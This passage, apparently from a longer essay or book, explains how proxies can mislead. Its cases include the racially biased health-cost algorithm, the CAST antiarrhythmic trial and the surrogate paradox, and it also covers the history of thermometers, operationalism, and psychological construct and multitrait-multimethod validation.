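If A correlates positively with B, and B with C, then A and C are guaranteed to correlate positively only if the squares of the first two correlations add up to more than 1. Two equal correlations would each have to be above 0.707. Trends in American state tests and in NAEP correlated at roughly 0.8. Suppose, with an invented figure, that NAEP trends correlated at 0.5 with later trends in adult earnings. The squares add up to only 0.89, so the correlation between state test trends and earnings trends could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92.

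Good Morning America retells a real case that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees baseball players, those with more hits tended to have more triples (hits that take the batter to third base) and more home runs. But players with more triples tended to have fewer home runs, presumably because hitting triples takes speed while hitting home runs takes strength.

Results this bad aren't typical. *When is correlation transitive* shows that if we know nothing else about the three quantities, our best guess for the correlation between A and C is ab, or 0.49 in the first example. The correlation is exactly ab if B screens off A from C and the relationships are linear, because U and V are then unrelated. Even so, if a and b are both 0.3, which counts as fairly strong in social science, we should expect a correlation of only 0.09 between A and C.

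### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can also predict well overall while making the same mistake about one group of people. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so they use algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care will cost the following year. The aim is to find people with great health needs, so cost is a proxy for need.

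The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selects patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

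Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The algorithm didn't use race, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport and childcare problems that keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor, and lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost was therefore bound to understate Black patients' needs.

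To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody could have known in advance, so the researchers also trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the top 3% of patients ranked by each algorithm.

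| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though all three algorithms find patients who are both ill and expensive. Someone checking only overall accuracy might have missed how much the choice of algorithm matters.

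The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. It counts only diagnoses in medical records, so it may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap in health is larger than 26.3%.

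The health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. So they use cost as a proxy for need, and need as a proxy for benefit. But a very ill patient may gain little from a nurse's visits, while the same visits may keep a less ill patient out of hospital. Even a perfect prediction of illness wouldn't settle whom to enrol, because that depends on how much the programme would help each patient.

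### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Clinical trials often measure a treatment's effect with a proxy called a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for measuring how patients feel, function or survive. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, add that there should be scientific evidence for expecting a surrogate endpoint to predict the benefit or harm that matters.

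In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, were more likely to die suddenly. Fatal rhythm disturbances often start in the same chambers, so an extra beat could plausibly set one off. Regulators had licensed drugs such as encainide and flecainide because they suppressed the extra beats, although nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths.

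The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before comparing the drugs with placebo, doctors tried the patients on encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats went away. By the end of March 1989, they had tested 2,309 patients and found a drug that suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). They then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to the active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well by the surrogate measure.

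The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. There was about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

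The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* page summarises a fuller analysis from 1991. Of 1,498 patients, 63 died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, but more patients on the drugs also died of shock after another heart attack. Nonfatal problems, including repeat heart attacks and fainting, were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those problems would have missed the danger.

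The investigators didn't know how the drugs caused the deaths. A later review, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017), describes a leading suggestion that the drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart, making it easier for a signal to circle back and re-excite the same tissue. A second part of CAST found similar results for moricizine. Another trial, SWORD, tested d-sotalol, which acts on a different electrical current, in similar patients. It also stopped early, after 5.0% of patients on the drug and 3.1% on placebo had died.

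### Prentice's criteria

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To make this easier to check, he set out two main conditions. The surrogate has to help predict the outcome, and it has to screen off the treatment from the outcome:

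P(death | surrogate and treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

Prentice states this in terms of rates, because trials follow patients over time. Let λ(t) be the rate at which patients who are still alive at time t die, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x the treatment. The conditions are then

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

He also excludes cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that cancel out exactly and leave the average risk the same.

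To see what the main condition requires, suppose that 10% of patients with many extra heartbeats die, compared with 2% of those with few, and that a drug cuts the share of patients with many extra heartbeats from 80% to 30%.

| | Deaths among those with many extra beats | Deaths among those with few | Share with many | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 10% | 2% | 80% | 8.4% |
| Drug with no side effects | 10% | 2% | 30% | 4.4% |
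| Drug with a fatal side effect | 15% | 7% | 30% | 9.4% |

The drug without side effects meets the condition, because patients with the same number of extra beats have the same risk whether or not they take it. The other drug suppresses just as many extra beats but kills 5% of patients in some other way. It fails the condition and increases deaths overall.

Most treatments do more than one thing, so few surrogates capture everything that matters. Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard this is even when side effects aren't the problem. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer as a surrogate for deaths, but a definition of "advanced" can fail the condition in two ways. If it is narrow, some women outside the category will still die of breast cancer, and screening may affect how many. If it is broad, the category will include cancers of differing severity,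 and women in it may have a better chance of survival if they went to screening.

It is also hard to show that a surrogate meets the condition. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, point out that a statistical test can reveal a remaining effect of treatment but can't prove there is none. A small trial may fail to detect an effect that exists.

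Randomisation doesn't fully solve the problem either, because researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun. Suppose a patient on the drug and a patient on placebo both have 20 extra beats an hour. The patient on the drug has that many despite taking something that suppresses them, so may have a more badly damaged heart. Comparing the two would make the drug look more dangerous than it is. In other cases the same kind of bias could hide real harm.

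Some researchers have instead estimated how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If a drug prevents four deaths per 100 patients, but only one after adjusting for the surrogate, the surrogate explains 75% of the effect. But the estimate is very imprecise unless the treatment effect is large. It can also exceed 100%. If the drug appeared to cause one extra death per 100 patients after the adjustment, the surrogate would "explain" 125% of the effect.

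### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. CAST is the standard example. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this can happen, drawing on work by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele.

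The treatment may do harm by another route, like the drug with the fatal side effect in the table. That drug prevents four deaths per 100 patients by moving half of them from many extra beats to few, but its side effect causes five, so one more patient per 100 dies. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives a real case from prostate cancer. High doses of diethylstilbestrol shrank tumours and delayed the disease, but patients lived longer on a low dose or a placebo. The high doses almost certainly damaged the heart.

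The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. Cities send more fire engines to bigger fires, so fires with more engines tend to do more damage. A city that tried to reduce damage by sending fewer engines would improve the surrogate and make the damage worse. Similarly, extra heartbeats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would leave the damage as it was.

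The least obvious possibility is that the treatment and the surrogate affect different people differently. Suppose a drug acts only through the surrogate and is given to two equally large groups of patients. In one group, it raises the surrogate by 3 units, and each extra unit shortens life by a month. In the other, it lowers the surrogate by 1 unit, and each extra unit lengthens life by three months.

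| | Effect of the drug on the surrogate | Effect of one extra unit on life | Effect of the drug on life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the patients | +3 units | −1 month | −3 months |
| The other half | −1 unit | +3 months | −3 months |
| Average | +1 unit | +1 month | −3 months |

On average, the drug raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate lengthens life, but the drug shortens every patient's life by three months. So evidence that the surrogate causes the outcome isn't enough to show that the drug helps, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also points out.

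Three conditions together rule out the paradox, according to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026):

1. With or without treatment, patients with a higher surrogate do at least as well as those with a lower one.
2. For every level of the surrogate, at least as many treated as untreated patients are above it.
3. At any given level of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

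Under the first two conditions, the change in the surrogate can only help, and under the third, the treatment's other effects can only help too. But checking the third condition requires knowing how treated patients fare on the true outcome, which researchers use a surrogate to avoid measuring. For a new drug, they have to rely on what they know about biology and similar drugs.

MacCormick and colleagues set out three questions for doing this, drawn from VanderWeele's work. Might the treatment do harm in some way that bypasses the surrogate? Might something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people when the outcome depends on it in another? Answering them takes judgement, but in CAST the answers should have caused concern. Lane and Tinker note that quinine, one of the first drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, was also one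 of the first that doctors linked to causing them.

Statisticians have also tried to define a good surrogate in terms of cause and effect. One approach divides a treatment's effect into a part that acts through the surrogate and a part that bypasses it, as with the four deaths prevented and the five caused in the earlier example. This requires knowing what would happen if someone could change the surrogate on its own, without the drug.

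Another approach, called principal stratification, considers what each patient's surrogate would be with the treatment and without it. If extra beats are a good surrogate, the drug shouldn't change the chance of dying for patients whose extra beats would be the same either way. But each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so nobody can observe both results to see who these patients are. Researchers have to make assumptions about the result they can't observe.

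### Looking across many trials

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing whole trials. They collect past trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and plot the treatment's effect on one against its effect on the other, with one point for each trial. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial should predict the effect on the outcome. Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for.

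This differs from a correlation among patients because each point comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, so patients who were sicker to begin with don't create a misleading pattern within a trial. In 1993 Ellenberg described the gap between the two kinds of evidence for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of prostate cancer. Doctors had ample evidence that PSA levels helped predict how patients would fare. But they were only beginning to learn whether patients whose PSA fell most after treatment were less likely to die, and they didn't yet know whether this held for different treatments.

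Past trials can also show how much a treatment must improve a surrogate before we can be confident that it improves the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that each one-point improvement in a surrogate predicts 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and that nearly all trials fall within 6 deaths per 1,000 of that prediction. A new drug would have to improve the surrogate by more than 3 points before we could be confident that it prevents any deaths. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect and consider it a practical alternative to a fixed cut-off for R².

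Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that a treatment with a small expected benefit can turn out to be harmful even when the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the outcome is very strong, because a small error can reverse the direction of the effect. When the expected benefits on both measures are large, the risk of harm can be negligible even if the correlation is weak. They also warn that the risk may be higher in a new trial if its patients differ from those in earlier ones.

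In their account, VanderWeele considered comparing results across trials the most effective way to assess the risk of the paradox. But this requires many trials that measured the true outcome, and it can't guarantee that the next drug will behave like the previous ones. A good average result can also hide harm to some patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes 2021 work that calculates limits on how many individuals could have a better surrogate and a worse outcome.

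### Why blood pressure works better

High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so lowering it doesn't make people feel better right away. By 1993 Ellenberg could cite an overview of randomised trials and two large trials in older patients showing that drugs that lower blood pressure also reduce heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore only had to show that their drugs lowered blood pressure.

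Before CAST, doctors had no trials like these for extra heartbeats, only the link with sudden death.

A new drug could still lower blood pressure but do harm in some other way. Prentice also points out that a surrogate may suit one kind of treatment and not another. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, but it would be a poor one for comparing cholesterol drugs, which could prevent heart disease without affecting blood pressure.

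Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, partly because of the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The intervention group improved their blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol relative to the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease didn't appear. He suggested the benefits of such changes may take years to develop and may never fully undo earlier damage. If so, someone whose blood pressure has just fallen to a healthy level may still have a higher risk than someone whose blood pressure has always been healthy.

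### What a faster trial costs

Researchers use surrogates mainly because they make trials faster and smaller. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 3% to 2%, and cuts a surrogate event, such as the return of a tumour, from 30% to 20%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level would need about 3,800 patients in each group if it measured deaths, but only about 290 if it measured the surrogate event. The surrogate event may also happen years earlier.

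Surrogates may also be cheaper to measure or less unpleasant for patients. Counting deaths can blur a comparison between treatments if many patients die of something else or switch to another treatment when theirs stops working. As Ellenberg argues for AIDS and cancer, patients who are ill now may miss out on an effective treatment while researchers wait for survival results.

But a smaller trial provides less evidence about harm. If the drug has a side effect that kills 1% of patients, a group of 290 would have about three extra deaths, which researchers could easily attribute to chance. Manyara and colleagues count limited information on harms among the main weaknesses of trials that rely on surrogates.

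A surrogate can also make a useless treatment look effective, or hide the benefit of one that works. Ellenberg describes a large trial of zidovudine in people with HIV but no symptoms. The drug affected their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, but didn't slow the disease or reduce deaths. In another trial, interferon gamma protected people with a rare immune disorder from serious infections, but had no effect on the laboratory markers that researchers thought explained its benefit.

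So the case for a surrogate depends on the evidence for using it with that kind of treatment, and on how much patients would lose by waiting for results on the outcome itself. In Ellenberg's account, the evidence is much better for blood pressure than for CD4 counts. Surrogates are common. Manyara and colleagues report that between 17% and 78% of trials use one as a primary outcome, depending on the area of medicine and how a surrogate is defined.

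Readers can't weigh that evidence unless they know that a trial's main outcome is a surrogate. SPIRIT-Surrogate is a checklist for trial plans that use surrogates as main outcomes. It adapts nine items from SPIRIT, the standard checklist for trial plans. Manyara and colleagues developed it through a literature review, a survey with 195 respondents in the first round and 176 in the second, and a meeting to settle disagreements. A companion checklist, CONSORT-Surrogate, covers reports of finished trials.

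The guideline grew out of calls for researchers to say when they are using a surrogate, justify the choice and discuss its limits. In one of its examples, the average change in daytime blood pressure two months after patients enter the trial stands in for stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death.

The guideline also recommends that researchers consider recording the true outcome as a secondary measure, even if the trial is too small to give a firm answer on it. Those data can reveal harms and help others test the surrogate across trials. But SPIRIT-Surrogate is a guide to reporting. It doesn't prescribe methods for validating surrogates or require researchers to change their designs, so a trial plan could include every item on the checklist and still rely on a poor surrogate.

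The bodies that decide whether to pay for a drug can ask for more evidence. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence wants evidence that links the surrogate to survival or quality of life, and an estimate of the uncertainty. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has set cut-offs for how strong that link must be. Weir and Taylor recommend that regulators and payers give higher priority to formally evaluating surrogates. They also want more conditional approvals, in which patients get a drug early based on a surrogate and the authorities reassess it after a further trial measures the outcomes that matter to patients.

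These further trials can be hard to run. Ellenberg notes that doctors often change a patient's treatment when a marker such as the CD4 count gets worse. Patients in both groups may then be taking other drugs before anyone can compare how long they live. CAST could give a clear answer because half its patients received a placebo, even though their doctors had already found a drug that suppressed their extra beats.

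## Validating a measure when the property cannot be observed

The doctors who ran CAST could count deaths, so they learned that suppressing extra heartbeats didn't save lives. A psychologist checking an anxiety questionnaire has no such direct measure to compare it with. We know other people's anxiety only through signs such as sweating, friends' impressions and answers to other questionnaires, each of which is another proxy. If the questionnaire disagrees with the friends, either could be wrong.

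Validating a proxy is circular when the property cannot be observed. To find out how well the proxy tracks the property, we need to know the property's true value in at least some cases. But if we can learn those values only through proxies, we need a proxy we already trust.

Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how they dealt with it.

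### How thermometers became trustworthy

A mercury thermometer shows how far mercury has expanded, and we infer the temperature from that. If Y is the height of the mercury and X is the temperature, we need a rule that turns one into the other:

X = f(Y)

To check the rule, we would have to compare X with Y, but we can't observe X. Chang calls this "the problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" means relating to laws of nature).

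Instrument makers started with fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, but it's hard to confirm that the temperature is always the same without a thermometer. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to bring order to the subject. The best thermometers of the time differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. People already knew that the boiling point varies with air pressure, but the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air matters too. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before boiling explosively. Scientists got a dependable fixed point only by specifying the conditions and measuring the steam rather than the water.

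Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. Suppose we mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26, according to figures from Chang's book in NYU's course notes *Inventing Temperature*.

De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points. The mixture should be halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol gave 33.7. But the halfway figure is right only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton, whose theory of heat implied that it doesn't, thought the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc had calculated. Followers of a rival theory thought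 it was lower. They couldn't settle the matter without a thermometer they already knew to be accurate.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test, which was whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. He could check this without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
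|---|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250°C | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350°C | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one containing air about three-quarters as dense as the other. Their readings agreed to within 0.3°C up to about 340°C.

This test assumes only that an object has one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that give different readings for it can't both be right. No theory of heat is needed. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to correct for the small amount of air in its connecting tubes. This was safe enough because an error in that correction hardly affected the final reading.

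But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, as with Koretz's bathroom scale. The NYU notes point out that Regnault never showed that air expands in proportion to temperature. A thermometer containing a different gas read about 3° lower than an air thermometer at 320°C. Regnault was also fortunate that one type clearly did better. If several types had passed the test but disagreed, he could not have used it to choose among them.

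Chang calls the wider process "epistemic iteration". Scientists use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which may lead them to correct the original. For instance, Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device, which all gave about −40°C, close to the modern figure of −38.8°C. Each instrument was open to doubt, but it would be surprising if such different instruments all had the same error.

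### Defining the property by its measure

Another way out of the circle is to deny that a property is anything more than the procedure for measuring it. This view, called operationalism, comes from *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), in which the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

Bridgman had practical reasons for thinking this way, as Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways of measuring pressure. He was also impressed by Einstein's discovery that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to judge it. Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided the shock of relativity if they had always asked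 how they would measure what they were talking about.

Four years before Bridgman's book, Boring took a similar approach to psychology in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He offered "Intelligence is what the tests test" as a narrow starting point, to keep until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. The definition was also a useful corrective to public alarm over army psychologists' report that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring replied that one measured capacity stops growing at about that age, while people presumably keep gaining knowledge and skill throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons, whose value to the army nobody doubted, had scored poorly on the tests.

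The main objection to operationalism is that each new procedure would define a new concept. Bridgman accepted this for length. A ruler can't reach the moon, so we use the travel time of light. He thought that, strictly speaking, what this measures should have a separate name. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that concepts of length and temperature would then multiply endlessly, when the aim of science is a simple and unified account.

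If mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass defined two different concepts, Regnault's readings of 360.5 and 354 would not conflict, and he would have had no reason to prefer the air thermometer. It would also make no sense to ask whether a procedure is valid, since every procedure would correctly measure the concept it defines.

Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name for two procedures that give the same numbers wherever both can be used. He considered this a convenience, and thought that anyone who believed the two procedures measured the same thing had to show it. That seems reasonable. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, because mercury boils at such temperatures. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877°F for his air furnace, which is far too high.

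The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell that something was wrong with Wedgwood's figures without having a better thermometer. The figures put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times red heat, but anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Chang takes this as evidence that "temperature" already meant more than any one procedure. People knew that fires heat things, that hot things cool in air and that more fuel gives more heat, and they could check a new measure against this knowledge.

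### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed a way to validate psychological tests of properties that cannot be observed directly. A construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things we can observe. To validate a test, researchers work out what the network implies about the scores and check whether the actual scores fit.

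Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough to predict sweating, but not to show that the test measures anxiety. It might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset. They then imagine further results that fit anxiety much better than ambition. The scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

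Checking a measure against a single criterion would often be misleading. Psychologists developed one personality scale using hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors and pupils who dropped out of high school. None of these results defines the trait, but clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed them all, which is some evidence that it measures one thing.

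People can come to trust a measure more than the standard they first used to check it. Psychologists originally trusted the Binet intelligence test because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists asked what was wrong with the teachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to how people came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch.

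A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. For example, one psychoanalytic theory of paranoia implied that paranoid patients would give certain responses to inkblots. If they don't, the inkblot test and the theory can't both be right, but the result alone doesn't show which to give up.

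What researchers should conclude depends on how well supported each was beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that they are 90% confident in a test and 60% confident in a theory, and that these are independent. The prediction is sure to succeed if both are right and sure to fail otherwise. It then has a 54% chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.6) and a 46% chance of failing. If it fails, Bayes' rule gives

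P(test is right | failure) = 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46 ≈ 0.78

P(theory is right | failure) = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13

They should lose most of their confidence in the theory but only a little in the test. If the starting figures were reversed, they should mostly doubt the test.

When a prediction fails, someone who is fond of a test can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl say this leads to "delusion" unless the person goes on to find a better theory. A researcher who changes the theory to fit the result must also collect new data, because the old data can't test a theory adjusted to match them. Until that evidence is available, people who use the test shouldn't base final decisions on it.

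Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could express construct validity, but thought researchers could sometimes set limits on it. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that needs creativity, a tentative lower limit is 36% (0.60²). It is tentative because the test and the puzzle may both measure something other than creativity.

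Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists often mention "construct validity" but rarely quantify it with a network of predictions, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Two traits, two methods

Two tests may correlate because they measure the same trait, or only because they use the same method. People who tend to agree with every statement will get similar scores on any two questionnaires that count agreement. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, to tell these explanations apart.

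A simple model shows why this works. Suppose each score has three unrelated parts:

score = √t × trait + √m × method + √(1 − t − m) × noise

Here t is the share of the variation from the trait and m is the share from the method. If the traits are unrelated, and so are the methods, two scores correlate only through a shared trait or method. The table gives the result for two invented cases, followed by real data on 166 people that Campbell and Fiske took from a 1956 study by G. D. Mayo. The traits in that study were intelligence and effort, and the methods were peer ratings and objective measures.

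| Pair of scores | Correlation in the model | Traits matter more (t = 0.6, m = 0.1) | Methods matter more (t = 0.1, m = 0.6) | Mayo's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | t + m | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 and 0.84 (peer ratings only) |
| Same trait, different methods | t | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 (intelligence), 0.40 (effort) |
| Different traits, same method | m | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.66 (peers), 0.10 (objective) |
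| Different traits, different methods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 and 0.29 |

Repeating the same measurement gives 0.7 in both invented cases, so a reliable score may still mostly reflect the method. Scores mostly reflect the method if different traits correlate strongly when measured the same way, but the same trait correlates weakly when measured in different ways.

Mayo's peer ratings partly fit this pattern. Peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, but the objective measures of the two correlated at only 0.10. Much of the correlation between the ratings is therefore probably due to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of someone raises every rating.

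The correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 between methods seem to show that the ratings also contain real information about each trait. However, peer-rated intelligence also correlated at 0.46 with objective effort, perhaps because people take hard work as a sign of intelligence. Someone who had only the peer ratings of intelligence couldn't tell whether they were learning about intelligence or effort.

An older study of schoolchildren gave worse results. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, and the figure for honesty was 0.12. Part of the reason is that the word test was very noisy. We can correct for noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

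courtesy: 0.13 / √(0.82 × 0.28) ≈ 0.27

honesty: 0.12 / √(0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 0.22

These are still far below 0.74, so the ratings seem to have measured mainly whether classmates liked a child, or something similar.

Campbell and Fiske found this problem in most of the data they examined. In one study of rats, for example, hunger and thirst were hard to tell apart when researchers measured both with an activity wheel. The best results came from ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists. The trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with ratings by teammates who had lived with them for six days, but the correlation for "unshakable poise" was only 0.14.

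Campbell and Fiske count agreement between two methods as evidence of one trait, whereas Bridgman would have counted the methods as two concepts. They extend Regnault's test by requiring the methods to differ as much as possible, which makes a shared error less likely. The methods may still share a bias, or both may measure some third trait that nobody included. For example, a measure of social poise may be easy to distinguish from a measure of interest in art but impossible to distinguish from a measure of leadership.

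### Measuring too little, and measuring something else

The psychologist Samuel Messick later grouped the ways a test can fail into two kinds. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, the property it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores.

Cronbach and Meehl had already given examples of measures that leave out part of a property and measures that include something else. Some psychologists measured an animal's hunger by the hours since its last meal. If hunger means the body's need for food, this leaves out how much energy the animal has used. If many pupils misread the questions on a mathematics test, the test measures reading as well as mathematics.

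Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. A test containing only sums does not measure the ability to apply mathematics to practical problems. Adding word problems would cover more of the construct, but would also favour good readers. Examiners could keep the wording simple, or read the questions aloud to some pupils and see whether their scores rise. Correlations alone might not reveal either problem, because pupils who are good at sums also tend to be good at word problems and reading.

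### Must the property cause the score?

Messick held that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and depends on how well evidence and theory support those conclusions. Koretz takes a similar view of school exams. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts this view with that of Denny Borsboom and his colleagues, who hold that validity is a property of the test itself.

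*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a barometer is a valid measure of air pressure because changes in pressure move the needle. It may also predict tomorrow's storm, but it doesn't measure the storm, because a future storm can't affect today's reading. The definition therefore distinguishes measuring a property from only correlating with it, which successful predictions alone may not do.

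The causal view also allows that everyone may be mistaken. Chemists once believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston. Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009), in *The end of construct validity*, object that if validity depends on the evidence for an interpretation, measurements of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory and then became invalid, although the instruments had not changed. On the causal view, the measurements were never valid, because there was no phlogiston to measure.

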